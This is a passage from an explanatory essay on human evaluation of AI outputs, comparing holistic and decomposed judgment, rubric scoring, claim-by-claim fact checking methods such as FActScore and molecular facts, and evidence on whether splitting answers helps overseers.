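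In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, Cornelius and Lyness (1980) asked 115 workers to rate their own jobs on 13 scales, twice, some weeks apart. Some workers rated the job as a whole. Others rated each task in it, and then either an algorithm combined their task ratings or the workers rated the whole job themselves. The algorithm produced the closest agreement between workers. But whole-job ratings were about as stable over time (a correlation of 0.80 between occasions, against 0.82 with the algorithm) and matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts just as well. Workers who rated the tasks and then made their own overall judgment did worst on every measure, with a correlation of only 0.60 between occasions.

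Auditors who looked for signs of fraud showed a similar pattern in a 1997 experiment that Greatorex and colleagues describe. Those who worked through a checklist and then judged for themselves did worse than those who used no aid. Feeding the checklist answers into a statistical model or an expert system gave the best results.

In both studies, splitting gave people more to combine without helping them combine it. An overseer who fills in a ten-item rubric and then picks an overall mark by feel may have the same problem.

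A formula can go wrong too. Dawes says that adding up scores works when a higher score on each quality predicts a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. AI answers can break this condition because clear writing makes a correct answer more useful but a wrong one more persuasive. A formula that averages accuracy and clarity raises the score for clear writing in both cases.

### Scientific talks, posters and colleges

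The US National Institutes of Health once declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, made that comparison at scientific conventions. Participants gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Separate ratings led to closer agreement between raters in four of six sessions. Three of those differences were statistically significant, as was the difference across all six sessions combined. In a second study, of posters, separate ratings again produced closer agreement, but the difference was not significant.

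Both results concern reliability, not accuracy, because Arkes and colleagues had no independent measure of which talks and posters were best. Averaging each person's five ratings should by itself increase agreement somewhat, because random errors partly cancel.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) asked people to evaluate colleges and job applicants using four pieces of information about each. Participants also chose between pairs, which gave the researchers a ranking to compare with each person's ratings. Separate ratings matched this ranking better than overall ratings when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Fatigue is one possible reason, since rating 60 colleges on four qualities takes 240 ratings instead of 60. An overseer marking hundreds of AI answers faces the same burden.

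This comparison tests only whether people agree with themselves. The researchers also found that the four pieces of information explained more of the variation in the combined separate ratings than in the overall ratings. That result was almost guaranteed, because participants made the separate ratings by judging those four pieces one at a time.

Other work on splitting has the same limitation. Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, found that people made more consistent judgments when they broke a decision into parts and let a standard procedure combine them. A 1997 doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making*, also compared people's judgments with an objective standard and concluded that the benefit of splitting depends on which measure of success the researcher chooses.

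Participants in all three 2010 experiments preferred giving overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues suspected that overall ratings make it easier to slip in appealing but illegitimate criteria. In the experiment with job applicants, participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they rated qualities separately.

Managers and admissions officers like holistic judgment too. In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) say this is because it gives them more autonomy and professional status, they have more confidence in it, and many don't know the research comparing it with formulas. The researchers gave people a formula for predicting human performance and showed some of them a short video about why formulas do better. Those who saw the video relied on the formula more and predicted more accurately,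 but the gain in accuracy was gone a month later.

### When experts do well without a checklist

The best evidence against detailed splitting comes from medical exams in which trainees perform a task at each of a series of stations. An examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or uses a global rating scale, which asks for broader judgments of quality.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations with two surgeons at each. One surgeon completed a checklist and then a global scale, and the other used only the global scale. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Global ratings were also more consistent from station to station, with a reliability of 0.85 when used alone and 0.89 after a checklist, against 0.79 for the checklist. The pattern was very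 similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, so the advantage of global ratings went beyond reliability. Completing the checklist first did not make the global ratings significantly better.

A "global" scale often has raters score several qualities separately rather than give one overall mark. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. The global scales had six items on average, and the checklists had 19. So most of these studies compare a few graded qualities with a long list of yes-or-no actions.

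Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, compared detailed checklists with single global ratings. At the same eight stations, examiners used checklists for 39 medical students and gave 57 others one global rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable and had similar correlations with a multiple-choice test.

Ilgen and colleagues judge checklists more favourably than earlier researchers did. Agreement between examiners was about the same for checklists (0.81) and global scales (0.78), though global scales gave more consistent results across stations (0.80 against 0.69). The two usually distinguished junior from senior trainees about equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the global scale. Nearly all the studies tested technical skills, so the findings may not apply to reasoning. The same examiner also completed both forms in 39 of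 the 45 studies, so one set of ratings may have influenced the other.

The content of a checklist also matters. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) reports that a shorter list, limited to actions that affect the diagnosis, gave more accurate and more reliable scores than a longer one. It attributes this to the other items rewarding thoroughness rather than clinical reasoning, since trainees can perform them without thinking. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covered 144 residents, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with global ratings, compared with 0.85 for scores on a nine-item scale of competencies. The global and nine-item ratings were also weakly related to a separate test of knowledge, while the checklist scores were not.

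One difference between surgeons, who judge well overall, and Einhorn's doctors, who judged badly, is the information available. In the research on prediction, the formula and the expert had nearly the same facts. A surgeon watching an operation sees hesitation, wasted movement and near misses that a checklist may have no box for, and a formula based on the checklist can't use anything it leaves out. A yes-or-no item also gives a clumsy stitch and a perfect one the same tick. And an expert can recognise that a trainee skipped a step because it was unnecessary, whereas the checklist deducts a point.

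The tasks also differ. The surgeons were judging skill they could see, and the residents probably varied widely in skill, since they ranged from their first to their sixth year after medical school. Einhorn's doctors were predicting how long patients would live, and experts can easily be overconfident about that.

The case for a detailed list is therefore strongest when the overseer knows less about the subject than the person who wrote the list. The hospital doctor, unlike her colleague with screening experience, needs a prompt about false alarms.

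Research on essay marking does little to settle whether rating qualities separately helps evaluators. Findings conflict on whether teachers mark more reliably when they give one overall mark (holistic marking) or score qualities such as argument and grammar separately (analytic marking). Researchers also define the two methods in different ways.

### Separate ratings first, overall judgment last

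Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo designed the Mediating Assessments Protocol (MAP) to use separate ratings without giving up expert judgment. MIT Sloan Management Review explains it with the example of a company deciding whether to buy another:

1. The decision makers agree in advance on a handful of qualities to assess, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and the strength of the management team.
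2. The team studying the deal rates how strongly the evidence on each quality supports or opposes it. Each rating uses only the evidence on that quality and ignores how important the quality is.
3. Board members review the ratings one by one, first individually and then as a group, and accept or change them. They make no general comments about the deal, unless they discover something that rules it out, such as accounting fraud.
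4. They look at all the final ratings together, discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

The second and third steps are meant to limit the halo effect, and the delay before the last step keeps an early favourite from shaping the ratings. Judges can also rate by comparison with past cases. A venture capital firm that adopted the method keeps a list of founders it has met and asks which of them a new founder most resembles on a quality such as technical skill. Overseers could compare a new AI answer with old ones in the same way.

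MAP has no formula for combining ratings. Its designers advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because a formula cannot account for how qualities interact. They also advise against treating all qualities as equal, and recommend assessing any make-or-break quality first. Suppose, for example, that a careful judge gives the hospital answer 9 for accuracy, 5 for completeness, 3 for reasoning and 9 for clarity. The average is 6.5, although a panel with all the evidence would give the answer 3. A judge who first asked the make-or-break question, whether screening prevents deaths, would have found that the answer offered no good evidence that it does.

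The designers report no controlled test of MAP. Members of the venture capital firm said MAP had saved time and led to better decisions on several investments, but according to the article, "quantitative effects will take years to assess."

The main support for separate ratings comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the earlier intuitive ratings, which followed unstructured interviews. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. However, the army had changed the interview as well as the scoring, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from delaying the overall judgment.

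Other studies suggest that the last step can be useless or even harmful. The surgeons who filled in a checklist first gave no better global ratings than those who didn't, and the workers who rated their tasks before judging the whole job did worst. None of these people followed MAP, and the workers' jobs had many more parts than the handful it recommends. Given the army result, it is still a sensible precaution to average the separate ratings and use that average alongside the final judgment.

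### Rubrics for AI outputs

Researchers who use rubrics on AI outputs often report high agreement. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested language models as doctors' assistants. Eight trained annotators and an automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the same 3,864 rubric items for one model's replies and agreed on 95.4% of them. Agreement was lowest on items about integrating context, at 93.6% in English and 91.1% in Chinese.

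This shows that the automated judge can stand in for the annotators on this model's replies, but not that either is correct. Raw agreement is also high when most items have the same answer. If 90% of items were passes, two judges who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal a criterion missing from the list, since both judges used the same list.

Experts agree much less when they grade quality on a scale. *MATRI* (2026) had three medical professionals rate an AI system's answers to questions about maternal health. It measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for suitability to local conditions and only 0.14 for communication. Averaging these ratings would mix a fairly reliable score with one that depends heavily on who gives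 it.

Overall verdicts on AI outputs can be about as reliable as the better of these ratings. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts said which report they preferred in each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Kappa was 0.43 overall, and was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

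The last two studies used different outputs, experts and scales, so we can't tell which method is better by comparing their kappas. But in both, experts agreed more closely on things they could check than on matters of taste. This suggests that splitting by quality will improve reliability more if raters answer the checkable questions separately, so that disagreements about tone don't affect those ratings.

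Measuring accuracy would require AI answers with known faults, so researchers could plant errors and omissions like the wrong price and the missing false-alarm rate in the hospital example. They could randomly assign experts to give one overall mark, to complete a rubric whose scores a formula adds up, or to complete the rubric and then give their own overall mark. Including non-experts would show whether the rubric helps them more than it helps experts.

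## How an answer is cut into claims, and what the cut changes

A rubric's author decides what to judge before seeing an answer. In claim-by-claim checking, the parts come from the answer itself, but someone still has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and how much of the surrounding text each claim needs. These decisions can change the score of the same answer.

### The FActScore procedure and its successors

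Most claim-by-claim checking of AI text follows FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues used on AI-written biographies in 2023. They split each biography into short statements called atomic facts. InstructGPT, an AI model, drafted the lists of facts, and annotators revised them. The people who checked the facts against Wikipedia could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the request. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls the splitting step atomic fact generation and the checking step atomic fact validation.

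The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the AI system, and each biography cost about $4 to check. Min and colleagues therefore also built an automated version. They found that InstructGPT's unrevised lists of facts were close to the ones people made, so the automated version leaves the cutting entirely to the model.

FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy these fairly well, but when Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported PerplexityAI statements, they found that five were opinions, such as a journalist's praise for an actor, which the system had copied. They advise against using the method where facts are nuanced or debatable.

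Later methods try to keep such material off the list. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes two: VeriScore, which extracts only claims that a judge could verify, and CORE, which keeps only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. Filtering has a drawback, though. In a study of medical answers cited in the paper, VeriScore and CORE often left claims out, while FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented ones.

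Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, set out the procedure in more detail. Their program takes one sentence at a time, along with the user's question and two sentences on either side, and works through four steps:

1. Decide whether the sentence contains anything checkable, and keep only that part.
2. Rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, replacing words like "it" and "they" with names.
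3. Note any relationship that the claims must preserve, such as a cause, a comparison or a negation.
4. Split the sentence into the smallest claims that still preserve those relationships.

### Cutting the hospital answer by hand

Sentence 3 of the hospital's screening answer is easy to cut. "The test needs one blood sample and gives a result within a day" becomes two claims:

- The new blood test for the disease needs one blood sample.
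- The new blood test for the disease gives a result within a day.

Sentence 5 is harder: "Of patients whose disease came to light through screening, 85% were alive five years after diagnosis." Someone determined to make the smallest possible claims might write:

- Some patients' disease came to light through screening.
- 85% of patients were alive five years after diagnosis.

The first claim is trivial and the second is false. Sentence 6 gives a figure of 50% for patients who first saw a doctor because of symptoms, so the figure for all patients must be lower than 85%. The sentence has to stay whole, because cutting it turns a true statement into a false claim that a checker would blame on the AI.

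The claim about screening also needs context that the answer doesn't provide. The screening might have used the new blood test or an older method. If the person cutting the answer writes "screening with the new blood test", they may be adding a claim that the AI never made. If they write only "screening", a checker might accept a study of a different test as support.

Sentences 5 and 6 together also make a comparison, which the third step is meant to preserve. A careful list would add the claim that patients diagnosed through screening survived five years more often than those diagnosed because of symptoms. The first step removes sentence 10, the recommendation, along with its "therefore", although it is the part of the answer the hospital will act on.

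### One sentence, three scores

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate good and bad cuts with an invented sentence, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, not a food critic. Checking three of their cuts against these facts gives three different scores.

| Claims on the list | Correct | Score |
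|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Babbage was a French mathematician; a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Babbage was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The last list is defective because it omits most of the sentence. The first two cover everything the sentence says and add nothing, so they differ only in how finely they divide it.

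Wanner and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. They used several methods to cut the same biographies, written by 12 AI models for the FActScore study, into claims, and the FActScore changed with the method. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) reports that the average number of claims per biography in this comparison ranged from 20.2 with one earlier method to 32.9 with another.

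Wanner and colleagues' own method cuts answers into even smaller claims. It draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts are that a thing has a property or that things are related. On average, the original sentences supported 42.3 of its claims per biography. Wanner and colleagues treat a higher number of supported claims as a sign of a better cut, if the claims also look sensible on inspection. The count leaves out invented claims, but it can still rise when a list states the obvious.

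An answer's score depends as much on which claims are counted as on where the answer is cut. In Min and colleagues' published scores, an irrelevant fact counts against the AI just as an unsupported one does. On this basis, PerplexityAI scored 71.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Recalculating from their averages without the irrelevant facts raises PerplexityAI's score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, which widens the gap from 13 points to about 21.

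Even with detailed guidelines, people can split the same text into different claims. In Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, two people independently listed the atomic facts in three German administrative documents, and seven language models did the same for 800 documents using the same guidelines. The guidelines had been revised several times and covered pronouns, conditions and the word "and". Agreement still varied widely between the two people, between models, and between people and models. They disagreed especially about how finely to cut and whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applied to. On their poster, the researchers ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". Three documents are too few to show how often people disagree, but the difficulties the researchers describe would arise in most texts.

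### Faithful lists that don't match

Audits from 2026 make claim extraction look much more dependable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims.

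Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 passages from AI answers to veterinary questions and found problems in the claim lists for 11 of them (9%). Five lists shifted the meaning slightly, three cut the text too coarsely, two left in a pronoun, and one included an uninformative claim. None of the lists contained anything invented or left anything out. When the researchers corrected the 11 lists by hand and scored those passages again, the scores moved by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006.

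These results don't contradict the disagreement that Schmidt and colleagues found, because they measure different things. An auditor checks whether each claim in a finished list follows from the text, and many different lists can pass that check, as the first two Babbage lists do. Schmidt and colleagues tested whether people and models starting from the same text would produce the same list. An extraction program can therefore make almost no errors and still produce a different score from an equally faithful program.

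The kind of text may also have mattered. Administrative documents are full of conditions about who qualifies for what, while the claims that Bouchard and colleagues audited came from biographies and descriptions of things like mountains and chemical elements. Both audits were small, and both teams were checking their own systems.

An overseer who finds a false claim on the list can infer from the audits that it was probably in the answer. The audits give less reason to trust scores, since equally accurate answers may get 0.9 from one program and 0.8 from another. Anyone comparing two AI systems should at least cut both systems' answers in the same way.

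### Too small to mean anything, too large to check

Gunjal and Durrett argue that atomic facts often leave out too much context to be checked reliably. Their example is the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986," from an AI-written biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If "she" is replaced with just "Ann Jansson," evidence about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves the problem. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but a checker would then have to confirm those details too, and few documents about her mention them.

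They propose two criteria for what they call a molecular fact:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim means exactly what it meant in the original answer.
- **Minimality:** of all the rewordings that achieve this, the claim is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

An overloaded claim, one that contains extra facts, can make a checker blame the wrong part of an answer. Suppose someone rewrites a claim from the hospital answer as "The new $40 blood test gives a result within a day." The test gives a result within a day but costs $60, so a strict checker would reject a true statement about speed because the price is wrong.

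Gunjal and Durrett tested how often this could happen, using 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They had a language model add context to each claim, then looked for rewritten claims that had absorbed a second fact. For each of these, they generated an article that supported the rest of the answer but not the extra fact. With simple instructions for adding context, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported. The researchers read these cases and judged that 72.5% of them did contain too much, which is about 10% of all claims. With stricter instructions, 3.9% of all claims became unsupported, and the researchers judged that 43.8% of those contained too much, or about 2% of all claims. The average for the two sets of instructions is about 6%.

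If each claim has a 6% chance of being wrongly blamed for another claim's fault, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a 15-claim answer is about 60%. But the researchers wrote the evidence to expose this problem, so the rate is probably lower with real documents.

Claims can also be too small for the method used to check them. Bouchard and colleagues tested each claim by turning it into a question, asking the AI that question several times, and seeing whether the answers agreed. This method fails on the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The original sentence listed all five professions, so a question about it had one complete answer.

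Magomere and colleagues compared methods that cut texts into claims of very different sizes. An automated checker judged the claims, and the researchers combined its verdicts to decide whether each text as a whole was supported. The scores below are out of 100 and give equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. DyDecomp first decides whether a text needs splitting.

| Method | Claims per text | Score |
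|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

Magomere and colleagues had given their program an advantage by training it to suit the checker. But VeriScore also beat FActScore, and both used the same model without special training. Three people judged the lists without knowing which method had produced them. They found FActScore's lists as complete as the best of the others but full of overlapping claims. Some claims were pointless, such as one that 12 February 2025 is a date.

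DyDecomp, the coarsest method, failed differently. On a set of long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, it recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The researchers suggest that a large claim containing one error is hard to refute because a search for evidence mostly turns up material about the true parts.

The number of claims is only a rough guide to the right claim size, because these methods also differ in what they leave out. Testing the effect of size alone would require keeping the content fixed and varying only where the cuts fall.

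Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, came closer to such a test, though with ratings of quality instead of factual claims. People evaluated six imaginary jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on 12 specific attributes, and repeated the evaluations two weeks later. The more finely the evaluation was split, the less their scores changed between sessions, but each further split helped less than the one before. The correlation between the two sessions' scores did not rise significantly, so splitting may not help people rank the jobs more consistently. Cho measured only reliability, and there was no known best job to check the ratings against.

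### What a ready-made list does to its reader

A list of claims can represent an answer poorly, but it can also change what its reader believes even if every claim on it is faithful. Two lines of research in psychology suggest how.

The first is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed to explain why people give different probabilities to the same event when its description changes. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" are the same event, but people generally judge the second description more likely. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

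*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Spelling out, or "unpacking", what *A* includes tends to increase *s*(*A*), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. This raises the judged probability of *A*, whereas unpacking *B* lowers it.

A list of claims unpacks the ways an answer could be wrong. Suppose the doctor on the purchasing committee has checked nothing yet, and someone asks her how likely the answer is to contain an error. If support is 2 for "there is an error" and 8 for "there is no error", she will say 20%. Now suppose she sees the ten claims and has to say how likely it is that at least one is wrong. She remembers that prices go out of date and that published figures vary. If support for an error rises to 6 and support for no error stays at 8, her estimate becomes 6/14, or 43%. Support theory therefore predicts that a list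 will make readers more suspicious of the same answer, and that a finer list will make them more suspicious still.

Extra suspicion helps only if the reader was too trusting to begin with. The hospital answer contains an error, so 43% is an improvement on 20%, but it would be worse if the answer had no errors. The extra suspicion should shrink as the doctor looks claims up, because evidence replaces her guesses, and should persist for claims she can't check.

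The direction also depends on what the list unpacks. If someone presents the same statements as reasons to adopt the test (it's quick, it's cheap, three neighbouring hospitals use it), they strengthen the case for adoption instead. How an overseer gives verdicts may matter too. Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give to the parts of an event tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole, and that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies. Asking how many claims in a hundred like these would be wrong might therefore inflate suspicion less than asking for the probability that each one is wrong.

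The second line of research concerns what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Some people saw a tree with several major branches removed. Every tree had a branch for all other problems, so people who saw the shortened tree should have counted the missing causes there.

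Even experienced mechanics raised their estimate for "other problems" by only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse. Suppose the removed branches account for 40% of failures and other problems for 8%. People who see the shortened tree should put "other problems" at 48%. Someone who makes only half the adjustment puts it at 28% and overestimates the causes still shown. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, but still didn't adjust completely.

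These results predict that an overseer with a ready-made list will worry too little about anything missing from it. If a program fails to extract sentence 8, the doctor may check the other nine claims without questioning the $40 price, even if the full answer is on the desk beside her. The same should apply to facts that the AI itself left out, such as the false-alarm rate. Her colleague with screening experience would be more likely to notice either gap, but might still miss it.

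The people in these experiments were estimating how often cars break down, whereas an overseer is checking a text and can compare the list with the answer. But the prediction is still a reason for caution about the audits of claim extraction, because the auditors also had to notice what was missing from a finished list. Bouchard and colleagues found three missing claims, but they may have missed others.

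Adding a line for "anything else wrong with this answer" is unlikely to be enough, because people who saw the shortened fault trees had a similar line and underused it. An overseer might do better to read the answer and write down her own concerns before opening the list.

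## Whether small pieces are easier to check

Splitting an answer into claims helps an overseer only if she can judge the claims better than the whole answer. In the estimation experiments, splitting worked when people found the parts easier than the whole. Two older studies tested this with people checking AI outputs, one using summaries and the other using computer programs. The AI systems in those studies are long out of date, but human judges haven't changed.

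### Summaries judged whole and clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of 162 papers on summarising long documents. Of the 44 in which people evaluated long summaries, 37 had them judge the whole summary and only 6 had them judge smaller pieces. Just 12 reported how closely the judges agreed.

The researchers then compared the two methods on the same 120 summaries. Some were of science fiction stories about 5,000 words long, and the rest were of medical papers about 3,000 words long. Judges assessed how faithful each summary was to its source. In the whole-summary method, three people rated each summary, using a scale of 1 to 100 for stories and a five-point scale for medical papers. In the split method, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three people said whether the source supported each clause. A summary's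 score was the share of its clauses that the source supported.

The table shows the standard deviation of the judges' scores on a 100-point scale. A lower figure means closer agreement.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

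Some of this improvement comes simply from averaging over many clauses. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and three judges each flip a coin for every clause. Their scores would cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of about 11 points (50 divided by the square root of 20). Judges who read nothing would therefore agree more closely than judges scoring whole summaries do on average.

The real judges clearly weren't guessing, since their kappa on individual clauses was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for medical papers, and coin flippers would get about 0. But the fall from 14.0 to 7.8 doesn't show how much better they judged. The comparison is also harder because different people did the two kinds of judging and because the rating scales are coarse. One step on a five-point scale is worth at least 20 points out of 100, so a standard deviation of 11.8 is roughly what three judges get when two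 agree and the third is one step away.

These results don't measure accuracy, because nobody knew the correct scores for the summaries. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, which suggests that they measured much the same thing on average. Krishna and colleagues tested accuracy separately by planting errors, such as a swapped name or an added "not", in 50 clauses and leaving 50 others unchanged. Judges gave the correct verdict on 93% of the clauses. But nobody rated those summaries as a whole, so we can't tell from this figure whether splitting them made judges more accurate.

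Accuracy also depended heavily on who was judging. On a similar screening task with planted errors, workers with good approval ratings on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk were right only 62% of the time, even though they were answering yes-or-no questions about single clauses. Guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time.

A short clause can be slow to check because it can depend on a long story. In the test with planted errors, judges took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds for each of the first five, because they were still learning the story. Almost all the judges who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source before they could start. Highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause sped up the first few clauses but made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

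Splitting therefore produced separate verdicts, but reaching them still required reading the whole story. This is a problem for factored evaluation, because twenty judges with one clause each would all have to read the same story or judge without knowing it.

For a single judge, though, splitting may add little time or expense. The instructions for rating whole medical summaries allowed 35 minutes for three summaries of the same paper, or about 12 minutes each. Judging twenty clauses at 41 seconds each would take about 14 minutes. At $15 to $20 an hour, either method costs about $4 per summary. This comparison is rough because the two timings come from different texts.

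A judge can also save time by checking a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all the clauses, although the judges' scores varied 30–40% more. Checking half may be good enough for comparing systems that make many mistakes, but an overseer who checked half the claims in the hospital's screening answer would miss the wrong price half the time.

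### Repairing a program in pieces

Accuracy is easier to measure with programs, because anyone can run them and see whether they work. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to fix faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming-contest problems. Eleven of the participants were experts, some of them medallists in national or international contests. The other 19 could solve medium-difficulty practice problems but rarely hard ones.

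Participants saw programs in one of four forms:

- the original program
- a mechanical split, which moved every loop and every "if" statement into its own function (a named block of code)
- a split that GPT-4 made after seeing a few basic examples
- a "learned" split that GPT-4 made after seeing which earlier splits had helped programmers and why

The researchers checked that the split programs gave the same outputs as the originals on test cases, so splitting a program did not fix it.

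The learned split raised the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired from 30% to 63%, and the share that experts fully repaired from 57% to 90%. Non-experts with the split did about as well as experts without it. They also reached an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40.

Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, which fits the estimation research. The benefit was very small for programs that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes and large for those that took them more than 40 minutes. Some of that difference may be chance, because a problem that takes unusually long on one attempt will tend to take less time on the next.

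Wen and colleagues found that the mechanical split did not effectively help people, even though it produced more and simpler pieces than the learned split. It averaged 4.5 functions per program against 3.1 on one set of problems, and 5.2 against 4.3 on another. Its pieces were also the simplest of any split by a standard measure of code complexity, which counts the possible paths through the code.

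A loop is often only part of a step in the solution, so someone who reads only the loop still has to work out what it is for. The learned splits tended to give each function a job that a programmer could compare with the problem. In one program, two functions handled two special cases, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. In another, about a row of doors, people could see from the functions that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected one another. Both faults were in the program's overall plan rather than inside a single piece, and people found them because the pieces made that plan visible.

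People were also bad at predicting which splits would help. Three programmers compared pairs of splits without repairing anything and voted on which would be more useful. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from earlier repairs. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a list of claims will help her just because it looks neat.

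This study gives much better evidence on accuracy than the one on summaries, but repairing a program differs from judging one. The participants knew that every program had a bug, and they could run their code and submit it for testing as they worked. The doctor on the purchasing committee doesn't know whether the hospital answer contains an error, and she can't run a recommendation to see whether it fails. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

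### Single claims are still hard

Two studies from October 2026 show how hard checking remains after an answer is split into small pieces. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of training language models to make fewer false statements. To audit the study's automatic scoring, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from AI answers. They worked from written guidelines, up to ten search results for each claim and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages.

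| Question about the claim | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do the search results support it? | 78% | 0.50 |
| Is it relevant to the request? | 84% | 0.54 |
| Does Wikipedia support it? | 82% | 0.64 |

Two specialists, given the same evidence, disagreed about web support for more than one claim in five. They agreed that 24 of the 300 "claims" were not claims. Their kappa of 0.50 is only slightly higher than the 0.43 for experts who compared whole research reports in the study of AI-written reports described earlier. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the specialists still fell well short of full agreement when judging small pieces.

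The sample may have been harder than usual because the researchers balanced it between claims their automatic scorer had accepted and claims it had rejected, and between relevant and irrelevant claims. Agreement on a random sample could be higher.

The verdict on a claim can also depend on which source the judge checks. Amatya and colleagues had an automatic checker compare the same biography claims with web search results and then with Wikipedia. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

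Checking claims is also expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked every claim, using up to ten web pages the researchers had already found on trusted sites. Each check took about three minutes and cost $2.50, so each claim required about nine minutes of work and $7.50.

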